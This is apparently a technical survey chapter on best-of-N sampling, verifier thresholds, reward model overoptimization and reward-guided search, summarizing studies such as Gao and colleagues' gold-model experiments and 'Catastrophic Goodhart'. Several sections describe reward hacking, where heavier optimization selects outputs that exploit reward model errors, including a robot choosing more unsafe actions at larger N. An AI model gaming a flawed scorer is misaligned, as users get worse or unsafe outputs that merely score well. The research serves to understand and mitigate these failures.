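A reward model with graded scores becomes a pass/fail verifier once the developer sets a threshold. Raising the threshold tends to reject more incorrect answers, but also more correct ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It usually starts at the origin, where no answers pass, and ends where all of them do. Best-of-N has no fixed threshold, but the top score tends to rise with N, so raising N works much like raising the threshold.

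Dorner and colleagues prove that for a given prompt, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on p and this curve:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) · N · ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and T(F) is the true positive rate at false positive rate F. The subtracted term is the probability that a wrong answer gets the highest score. For a given wrong candidate, let F be the share of wrong answers that outscore it. Then ψ(F) is the share of all the policy's outputs that score below it, so the candidate outscores the other N − 1 with probability ψ(F)^(N−1). The integral averages this probability over wrong answers, and (1 − p)N is the expected number of wrong answers in the pool.

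For N = 2 the formula reduces to

accuracy = p + p(1 − p)(2 · AUROC − 1)

where AUROC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Pairwise accuracy is therefore exactly the right measure for a pool of two. As N grows, ψ(F)^(N−1) shrinks to almost nothing except near F = 0, and only the start of the curve still counts. If the curve leaves the origin with slope m, accuracy approaches

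mp / (mp + 1 − p)

The slope is the ratio of t to f among the very highest scores. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin and accuracy approaches 100%.

The difference can be large. The three verifiers below all have t − f = 0.2 and an AUROC of 0.6. The policy is right 10% of the time, and the system returns a random candidate if none passes.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy, N = 2 | N = 16 | N = 64 | Limit |
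|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 11.8% | 33.5% | 74.8% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 11.8% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 100% | 80% | 11.8% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |

The best of these for selection rejects four out of five correct answers. Its drawback is cost, since only one answer in 50 passes.

A result in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) implies that if the system keeps sampling until an answer passes, accuracy rises above the policy's own by p(1 − p)(t − f)/s. Filtering therefore helps when t − f is positive and hurts when it is negative, and the same is true of training. The gain is also larger when s is smaller, so a strict verifier can do much better than a lenient one with the same t − f.

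A developer can't learn from a small trial which row of the table applies. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any scorer with a limit below 100%, and any range of N the developer has already tested, other scorers would give practically the same results in that range and then approach 0% or 100%. For the limit to be 0%, true quality must fall as N grows. In their experiment on one question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and several language-model verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to N = 3 but different accuracy at larger N. On the full GSM8K test set, a 4B verifier matched a 32B one when the system sampled few answers but fell behind when it sampled more.

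Iyengar's results show that how well a scorer ranks its top candidates can vary widely between subjects. Weaver scores answers by combining the outputs of many weaker verifiers. On MATH-500, returning its top-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy for pools of 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that a judge accepted. On GPQA, the same method reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per candidate. On SWE-bench Verified, returning the top-scoring patch beat every fixed threshold Iyengar tried once the system had at least two attempts.

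Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a shift in all of them doesn't affect its choice. Such a shift can happen when a developer replaces the policy with a stronger one, whose wrong answers tend to look better. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Reward models showed a similar effect on MATH-500. For 16 of 19, wrong answers from a 70B Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8B one. But the stronger model's correct answers also scored higher, and the effect disappeared after Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed. A system with a fixed threshold has to be retuned after such a shift, and pass/fail tests can't be retuned this way because they have no threshold.

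### Selecting without the answer key

In training, a developer can check outputs against stored answers or hidden tests, but users rarely supply either. Most theoretical studies of selection still assume an accurate verifier, which Mukherjee and colleagues point out is seldom available in practice.

Coding benchmarks show the gap between a perfect verifier and a realistic one. The strongest verifier in *Test-Time Self-Play* runs both the public and private tests of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Those tests also define which programs count as correct, so this verifier makes no errors by construction. A deployed system would have the public tests at best. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for another benchmark, CodeContests, to compare its public tests with the full set. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems, but accepted many on a minority. Extra samples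 quickly stop helping on those problems, and a good average would hide this.

Without usable tests, the system has to rely on a learned prediction of whether an output would match the answer key. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to make this prediction for a 1.5B reasoning model. They had the model solve problems from DeepMath-103K, a dataset with known answers, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer matched. They trained the network to predict these labels from the model's internal activations. At test time, on five other sets of mathematics problems, the network chose among up to 64 solutions without access to the reference answers.

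Unlike most reward models, this network reads all the candidates together before scoring any of them, so it can take into account, for example, that several solutions reach the same answer. It improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over strong alternatives. Kim and colleagues also used it to stop generation as soon as one answer's predicted chance of being correct passed a threshold. This matched the best accuracy of other verifiers in less than half the time. Early stopping requires accurate probabilities as well as the right ranking, because an overconfident predictor will stop too soon even if it ranks every answer correctly.

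When a predictor replaces the answer key, a developer should also measure its accuracy on real users' prompts. Best-of-N applies the reward model to prompts that arrive after deployment, as Razin and colleagues note, and high accuracy on the training prompts may not carry over to them. Estimating the ceiling for real users requires correctness labels on a sample of their prompts. Iyengar's method needs a labelled pilot of this kind, typically with 8 to 64 answers per problem. On new problems, it chose settings that performed within about 0.8 percentage points of the best available, but those problems came from the same benchmarks as the pilot.

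## How hard reranking pushes on a reward model, and when quality falls

Whether best-of-N pushes harder on the reward model than training does can depend on how pressure is measured. Best-of-N always returns the output with the highest score, and Liu and colleagues write that it "sharpens" the problem RLHF already has with flawed reward models. But OpenAI's figure of 60,000 samples seemed to suggest less pressure, because it implied that reranking rarely moves outputs as far as reinforcement learning does.

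### How far best-of-N moves the outputs

The KL divergence of best-of-N follows from a short argument. Give each output a rank u, the share of the policy's outputs that score below it. A random output is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1. The best of N outputs has a rank below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, N · u^(N−1), while a single random output has a density of 1. Best-of-N therefore makes an output of rank u

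N · u^(N−1)

times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With N = 4, the highest-scoring outputs become four times as likely and a median output half as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-N returns. Since log u averages −1/N over those outputs,

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This comes to 0.6 nats at N = 4, 3.2 at N = 64 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. Once N is large, each doubling of N adds about 0.7 nats.

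Best-of-N can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of N. If the policy produces an output once in a million samples, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, however high the reward model scores it. Training has no such limit and can make the same output the policy's usual answer.

The formula is exact if outputs never tie or repeat. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general it is only an upper bound, although earlier papers had used it as an equality. For example, if a policy gives two answers, each half the time, best-of-N can at most make the better one certain. That is a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.7 nats, but the formula keeps growing with N. The paper also proves that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With N = 64 and no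 output likelier than one in a million, the error is less than 0.01 nats. This condition usually holds for long answers but not for one-word answers.

Ties matter most with pass/fail verifiers. If a verifier accepts a share s of the policy's outputs, best-of-N can at most return an accepted output every time, which limits the KL divergence from the policy to log(1/s). The weak verifier described earlier accepted 42% of the answers to the harder prompt, so the KL divergence from reranking with it cannot exceed 0.9 nats.

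### The gold-model experiment

To find where quality starts to fall, researchers need the true reward of a great many outputs, and human labels would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers kept a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N in some experiments and PPO in others, and tracked the gold score.

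Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fit the results:

best-of-N: R = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Each method has its own constants. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted a run up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there would be infinite.

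If α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative round numbers and not fitted values, the best-of-N curve is R = d(1 − 0.25d). It peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or about 150 samples.

| N | KL (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

On this curve, 16 samples give 90% of the largest possible gain. A developer who goes from 150 samples to 1,000 uses almost seven times as much compute and loses 5% of the gain. The whole gain disappears only at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

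Larger proxies had a smaller β, and their gold scores peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than a smaller policy because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the more capable policy didn't exploit the reward model's errors any sooner.

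Results for single prompts are much less orderly than these averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" with N = 10. With N = 100 it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. With N = 30,000 it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. So the gold model has errors of its own, which the experiment can't detect.

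### Comparing the pressure of selection and training

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. Best-of-N changes an output's probability only because of its proxy rank, so all of its KL goes toward a higher proxy score. Training can also change the policy in ways that affect neither reward, such as favoring one of two equivalent phrasings, and these changes add to the KL. In training without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while in best-of-N it grows roughly with the logarithm of N.

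Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the set-up with open models, and PPO moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N did. They stopped best-of-N at 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. They ran PPO for 3,000 steps and plotted the results up to 150 nats, which most runs did not exceed. Best-of-N would need about 10^44 samples to reach 100 nats. They calculated KL differently for the two methods, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

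The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, but it then peaked at a higher gold score.

In OpenAI's comparison, the figure of 60,000 samples shows that training moves further from the reference policy than reranking does, but much of that distance may therefore have nothing to do with the reward model's errors. OpenAI warns in the same post that "not all nats are equal". It also reports that best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, even though best-of-64 is worth only 3.2 nats by the formula. OpenAI suggests that the many attempts may have helped partly by letting the model visit more websites.

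| Measure | Comparison it supports | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Different settings of one method, such as N = 16 and N = 64 | Selection against training |
| Proxy score | Selection against training, with the same reward model | Different reward models, whose scales may not match |
| N | How much more likely reranking can make a rare output | Anything involving training, which has no N |

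By these measures, selection applies more pressure than training per nat of KL, but training usually reaches a much larger total KL, so selection does not always apply more pressure. At equal proxy scores, neither method is consistently worse for quality, and training reached the higher peak quality in the one experiment that compared them closely.

A low KL divergence doesn't make training safe, either. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but not a higher gold score. The penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

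### Noise that only dilutes the gain

An imperfect reward model doesn't have to make quality fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, where both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero. Gao and colleagues prove that an output with proxy reward c then has an average true reward of

c · Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(error)]

The fraction stays the same however large c becomes. If the error has the same variance as the true reward, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward.

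With both variances at 1, best-of-100 gives an average proxy reward of 3.5 and an average true reward of 1.8. Best-of-10,000 raises these to 5.4 and 2.7. A perfect scorer would have reached true rewards of 2.5 and 3.9, so the error reduces the gain, but more samples still help. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart. Since their gold scores fell, another kind of error must have been involved.

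### Heavy-tailed errors

Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model can eliminate the gain from reranking. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied selecting outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is much like best-of-N with a large N. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality, the average true reward falls back to the policy's average without selection as the threshold rises.

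Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². The largest error is then typically around 10 among 100 outputs and around 100 among 10,000. If the true reward follows a normal distribution with variance 1, the best true reward rises only from 2.5 to 3.9. At large N, the selected output is almost always the one with the largest error, and its quality is that of a randomly chosen output.

Such errors also make KL divergence nearly useless as a limit on training. In the same example, about one output in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that wrote such outputs once in a thousand attempts would raise its average proxy reward by at least 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy tails, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no more true reward than the reference policy.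 Best-of-N can't single out these rare outputs at such a low KL divergence, because it raises the probability of every output near the top of the ranking.

It isn't clear that real reward models behave this way. Kwa and colleagues had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short responses and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores were roughly normal. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens. The best one scored 2.2 against an average of 0.3, but Llama was so unlikely to write it that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, although they could search only a tiny part of the possible strings. They tested only two reward models, both small by current standards.

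### Errors that depend on the output

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the proofs in *Catastrophic Goodhart* imply that quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, though they can't rule out heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models.

They give an example of how little the error needs to depend on the true reward for this to happen. Let the true reward follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but for outputs between −1 and 1 it adds a normal error with variance 4. Its errors average zero at every level of quality and are not heavy-tailed. The highest scores still go to mediocre outputs, because only those can receive a large positive error. As the score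 threshold rises, the average true reward of the outputs above it returns to zero.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply similar reasoning to answers that are simply right or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. If correct answers score higher on average, accuracy improves from N = 1 to N = 2. But if wrong answers have the wider spread, the best of them eventually overtakes the best correct answer, and accuracy falls toward zero. The crossover comes at roughly

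N* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviation of correct answers' scores is 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the crossover comes at about N = 7. If it is 1.3, the crossover comes at about N = 260, and if it is 1.2, at about N = 270,000. A developer would therefore have to measure the standard deviations very precisely to predict the crossover. Real scores are also only approximately normal, and the formula doesn't account for how often the policy is right.

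This is consistent with the earlier result that normally distributed errors only reduce the gain, because that result assumed the error was independent of quality. Here the spread of the error depends on whether the answer is correct.

Even when accuracy never falls, a flawed reward model makes extra samples much less useful. With a perfect selector, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as N grows. Yano and colleagues find that under this model with normal scores, it shrinks no faster than a power of N.

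A reward model's errors can depend on an output's quality because the model learns from typical outputs but often gives its highest scores to unusual ones. Gao and colleagues give the example that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. They believe this kind of failure, which they call extremal Goodhart, causes most of the decline in their gold scores.

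*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives the same explanation for declines on reasoning problems. In one example, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah. A response repeats this fact but then calculates half of David's laundry instead. The response is wrong, but it is long and carefully laid out, and the reward model ranked it near the top of 1,000 responses. Penalizing responses that looked unlike typical ones removed most of the decline on GSM8K, which supports the explanation.

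### Declines on reasoning problems

Researchers encountered this problem before anyone had fitted curves to it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) described a system that wrote 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one that a learned verifier rated highest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots, cites this work as an early case in which too many samples lowered quality.

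Yu and colleagues measured some of the largest declines. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, with N up to 512.

| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, almost no correct answers remained among the reward model's choices. Formatting may explain some of this. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final answer on a specially marked line, and the reward model tended to favour long responses over concise ones that followed the instructions. A checker that looks for the marker could count an answer without it as wrong, even though a user might not mind.

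Yano and colleagues tested a wider range of cases. They used six reward models to score an existing collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and policy, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. As N grew, a perfect selector improved quickly, but the reward models often improved more slowly, levelled off or got worse. Correct answers had the higher average score in every setting they summarize, and wrong answers often had the wider spread of scores. When both are true, their theory predicts that quality rises and then falls.

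### Robots and personal writing

Khattar and colleagues used best-of-N to choose robot actions. Their policy, π0.5, turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It proposed N short movement sequences, a physics simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The robot chose again every five control steps, so optimization pressure could build up over an episode, as in guided search.

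The robot operated in an accurate simulator. The researchers put errors only into the copy used for scoring, either by adding noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. This let them compare each score with the one an accurate simulator would have given.

In one group of tasks, which involved simulated human hands, the scoring simulator made the arm too responsive. The robot safely completed 82% of episodes at N = 30 but only 70% at N = 75, and the share with a safety violation rose from 10% to 18%. Each figure comes from only 50 episodes, so the fall in safe completions is six episodes and could partly be chance. The researchers also chose to report this group because it showed the effect clearly.

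Across all 60 cases, using more candidates improved results on average. Safe completion rose from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75 with the faulty simulators, and to 49.8% with an accurate one. Simulator accuracy made a larger difference to violations, which fell from 10.3% to 4.5% with an accurate simulator but only to 9.1% with the faulty ones.

Khattar and colleagues took decisions with 75 saved candidates and applied a stricter rule that allowed only actions the noisy simulator predicted to be safe. The rule selected an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it chose from the first 5 candidates, and in 161 when it chose from all 75. The larger pool contained more unsafe actions that the simulator predicted to be safe. The rule couldn't filter these out, and some of them scored very well.

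A reward model can also fail to improve the output because it measures the wrong thing. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tried to pick the response closest to what a particular user would have written. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write up to 64 candidates for tasks such as headlines, answers to personal questions and explanations of recommendations. They then used four general reward models, most with 8 billion parameters, to choose among the candidates, and measured success by how much the wording overlapped with text the user had written.

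The general reward models mostly stayed flat or got worse as N grew, and improved only on recommendations, where the gains were slow. On longer answers, none of them beat a single random sample at any N. A selector that could see the user's text kept improving up to N = 64, so the pool contained good matches. The best general reward model captured at most 23% of the available gain on any of the nine datasets.

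The measure partly favours this result, because an answer can be better than the user's own text and overlap with it very little. A general reward model may have been choosing good answers that didn't sound like the user. But Ma and colleagues also trained a small ranking network on the policy's own candidates, and its results improved steadily with N on all three kinds of task, even though it had a few million parameters and the general reward models had billions. Both chose from the same pools, so the difference came from what each had learned to score highly.

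### Where more samples keep helping

Several other experiments showed no decline in the range tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA was still rising when Anthropic stopped at the equivalent of 256 samples. Coste and colleagues saw no decline up to 12,500 samples when they combined five reward models conservatively, even after they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons. With the mislabelled data, quality did decline when they simply averaged the five models.

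Such results apply only to the particular policy and reward model tested, and only up to the largest N tested, because Dorner and colleagues proved that scorers that perform similarly at small N can still perform differently at larger N.

Choosing N well can matter as much as choosing the reward model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N with the right N is optimal in both the samples and the computation it needs when judged by win rate, which is how often its output beats a competing one. With the same reward model, best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking if N keeps growing.

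## Search that scores unfinished outputs

Best-of-N scores only finished answers, so a solution that goes wrong in its first line still uses as many tokens as a good one. Guided search scores answers while the policy is still writing them and continues only the promising ones. This saves tokens, but it runs the scorer many more times per answer, and on partial answers (*prefixes*) that the scorer may never have learned to score.

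### Three search procedures

The simplest procedure is blockwise best-of-K. The policy writes K possible next blocks of, say, 32 tokens. The system scores each block together with everything before it, keeps the best one, and repeats until the answer ends. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this procedure against training methods. With K = 4, the policy generates about as many tokens as it would for four complete answers. A user can start reading once the first block is chosen, but with best-of-N must wait until all N answers are complete.

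Beam search keeps several prefixes at a time. If it keeps four and the policy writes eight possible next steps for each, the system ranks all 32 candidates together and keeps the best four, which may all extend the same prefix. The search ends with four complete answers, and the system still has to choose one.

Neither procedure can return to a prefix that it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search can look at alternatives repeatedly before it commits to anything. In the version by Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, the system runs 50 simulations before it chooses each token, and every simulation has four stages:

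1. **Select.** Starting from the current prefix, follow the token with the highest Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n) at each fork. Q is the token's estimated value so far, p is its probability under the policy, N counts visits to the fork, n counts visits to that token's branch, and c is a constant. Branches with few visits get a bonus, which shrinks as the visits add up.
2. **Expand.** At the first unexplored prefix, add the policy's most likely next tokens as new branches.
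3. **Evaluate.** Score that prefix, using the final reward if the text is complete.
4. **Back up.** Update the averages and visit counts along the whole path.

The system then chooses the next token based on how often the simulations visited each candidate. With 50 simulations per token, generation is roughly 100 times slower than ordinary sampling, although reusing parts of the tree reduces the slowdown somewhat.

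### What a score on a prefix can mean

All three procedures must score unfinished answers, and there are several options for what the score should measure. Suppose a policy has half-finished two solutions to the same problem. Solution A has no errors so far, but it uses a laborious method that the policy completes correctly only 20% of the time. Solution B contains an error, but the policy usually notices and fixes it, and reaches the right answer 70% of the time.

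| Quantity | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the finished answer | Doesn't exist yet | Doesn't exist yet |
| Correctness of the steps so far | Correct | Incorrect |
| Expected final reward | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Best possible final reward | 1 | 1 |

The expected final reward is the *value function*:

V(x, prefix) = average of r(x, y)

where y runs over complete answers that the policy writes from that prefix. It depends on the policy as well as on the text, so a policy that was better at long calculations would give solution A a higher value. A search that ranks prefixes by correctness would keep A, and one that ranks them by value would keep B.

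A reward model trained on finished answers doesn't learn to score unfinished ones. The Bradley-Terry loss compares the scores of two complete answers and never uses the model's score for a partial answer. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such a model may give prefixes arbitrary scores. Two reward models that agree on every finished answer could still disagree on every prefix. In practice the scores are unlikely to be random, because networks generalize from complete texts that resemble the prefix. But a prefix resembles an answer that stops mid-sentence, so a reply that gives some background before naming the South African president might score badly until it reaches the name.

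Liu and colleagues tested tree search on a chatbot task. Replies earned an average reward of 1.718 without search and 1.753 when a value model scored unfinished replies during the search. When the reward model scored them instead, the average was 1.700, slightly lower than without search, even though the same reward model graded the finished replies in all three cases.

Developers can train a value function using only finished answers and their rewards. They sample answers from the policy, score them, and train a network to predict the final score from every prefix. Answers that share a prefix often get different final scores, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is the prefix's value. Outcome reward models that score every token are value functions in this sense.

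Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, compared two 4B scorers in beam search on MATH-500. The one trained on human judgments of each step reached 59.8%, and the one trained only on final outcomes reached 75.2%. In a related test, training on step labels alone was slightly better for locating errors (58.3 against 56.2 on a benchmark for that task) but much worse for beam search (59.7% against 69.5%). Finding mistakes and predicting success are evidently different skills. The amount of data also affected the comparison, since outcome labels were more plentiful, and a 7B scorer trained on many more step labels reached 74.0%.

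The best scorer in the study combined both kinds of label and reached 78.6%. For each step, it estimated the probability that the step breaks a sound solution and the probability that it repairs a broken one. Removing the repair probability lowered beam search results by an average of 3.3 points, as one would expect if slips like the one in solution B are common.

Scorers can also reason before they give a score. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write out a check of every step. The model was trained on about 8,000 step labels and did better in guided search on MATH-500 than a conventional scorer trained on 712,000. But each check can run to thousands of tokens, and a search with four candidates at each of 20 steps needs 80 checks, so scoring the candidates could easily use more compute than generating them.

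### Reusing the value model from training

PPO trains a value model alongside the policy. Given a prefix, the value model predicts the reward that the current policy will eventually receive, net of the KL penalty. PPO uses these predictions as a baseline for measuring whether an answer turned out better than expected. Developers usually discard the value model after training, but Liu and colleagues kept it and used it to guide tree search.

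Search produced large gains on some tasks. When the goal was to continue a negative text in a positive tone, the trained policy succeeded 52% of the time alone and 87% with search. On the reverse task, success rose from 65% to 91%. Four times as much PPO training did not match search on these tasks. Search also cut a measure of toxicity by about a third. In chats testing helpfulness and harmlessness, people preferred the replies from search by only 5 percentage points.

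Best-of-50 used the value model to choose an output and gave almost no improvement on the tone tasks. This comparison somewhat favours tree search, because tree search could use the actual reward whenever a simulation reached the end of the text, while best-of-50 relied on the value model even for finished texts.

GRPO runs leave no value model behind, because the group's mean reward takes its place.

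Tailoring the value model to one policy may matter less than the definition suggests. Mudgal and colleagues trained a prefix scorer for one of Google's PaLM 2 models and used it unchanged to guide larger ones, where it performed about as well as best-of-N.

### How the pressure compounds

Each choice among K blocks has the same KL limit as best-of-N with N = K, and these limits add up along an answer. Mudgal and colleagues therefore give the bound

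KL ≤ B · [log K − (K − 1)/K]

for an answer of B blocks. With K = 4 and B = 20, this is 20 × 0.636, or 12.7 nats. Best-of-N would need roughly 900,000 complete answers to get that far, and the search generates about four answers' worth of tokens.

The difference is even larger for rare outputs. Best-of-4 can make such an output at most four times as likely, but choosing among four blocks 20 times in a row can make it up to 4^20 (about a trillion) times as likely.

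Selecting at every step helps when the scorer is good. Suppose an answer's quality is the sum of 20 independent, normally distributed block qualities, and the scorer measures each one perfectly. Choosing the best of four candidates for each block produces an answer 4.6 standard deviations better than the policy's average. Choosing the best of four complete answers gains only 1.0, and it would take around 300,000 complete answers to match the search. But the scorer's errors accumulate in the same way. If it slightly overrates long-winded steps, the search has 20 chances to pick one, and the answer can end up far wordier than any that best-of-4 would return.

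The 12.7 nats is an upper limit. The KL divergence is smaller when the policy would write almost the same block every time, because the candidate blocks then barely differ.

KL is a poor way to compare search with other methods, as it was for comparing selection with training. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded longer answers, blockwise search with K = 6 matched best-of-50 on both length and KL. By the formula, the equal KL implies answers about three blocks long. Length is an easy case because the reward contains no errors. With a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise search still improved the answers a great deal, but it won fewer comparisons than best-of-N at the same KL.

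The prefix scorers were probably the cause. Even between complete answers, they picked the one people preferred only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model whose scores they had learned to predict. Smaller blocks, which require the scorer to choose more often, generally gave a lower win rate at the same KL. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to KL below 10 nats because they considered policies above that badly overfitted. A search with four candidates and 20 blocks can exceed that limit.

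### When repeated sampling overtakes search

If a search drops every prefix that could have led to a right answer, it can no longer find one. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much this hurts performance. They used two 7B policies, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and ran beam search with either a value model or a process reward model that predicts step correctness. The search kept between 1 and 32 prefixes, with eight candidates for each one kept. They compared it with sampling the same number of complete answers independently, and counted a problem as solved if at least one finished answer was correct.

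Search easily beat repeated sampling when it produced a single answer. On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led by more than 20 points with one answer, but it was behind at 16 answers and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH benchmark, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four answers and led by around 20 points at 32.

The MATH results, broken down by difficulty, show where the losses came from. The figures are search's lead over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points.

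| Difficulty | Value model, 1 answer | Value model, 32 answers | Process reward model, 1 answer | Process reward model, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

This is a drawback for guided search, because people usually want it for hard problems. The losses were even larger on difficulty levels that Yu and colleagues left out of the scorer's training.

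The comparison favors search in one way, by allowing it roughly eight times as many tokens per finished answer, because it generated eight candidates for every prefix it kept. If both methods used the same number of tokens, the crossover would come earlier. However, counting a problem as solved if any answer is right favors repeated sampling. That scoring suits theorem proving, where a program can check all 32 answers, but a system that has to return one answer still needs to find the right one, and repeated sampling can lose much of its lead when choosing it.

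Yu and colleagues traced most of the failures to the scorer. They had the policy write several completions of each candidate prefix, and counted the prefix as good if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches guided by the value model, the search had at least one good prefix among its candidates at some step but kept none. This happened most often when good prefixes were rare. Generating more candidates for the first step made it more likely that at least one was good, but barely improved, and sometimes reduced, the chance that the scorer would keep a good one.

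They also finished each candidate prefix once and scored the complete draft with the same value model. This improved the choice of prefixes by 1.7 to 6.0 points for DeepSeekMath, which suggests that the value model scored finished solutions more accurately than unfinished ones.

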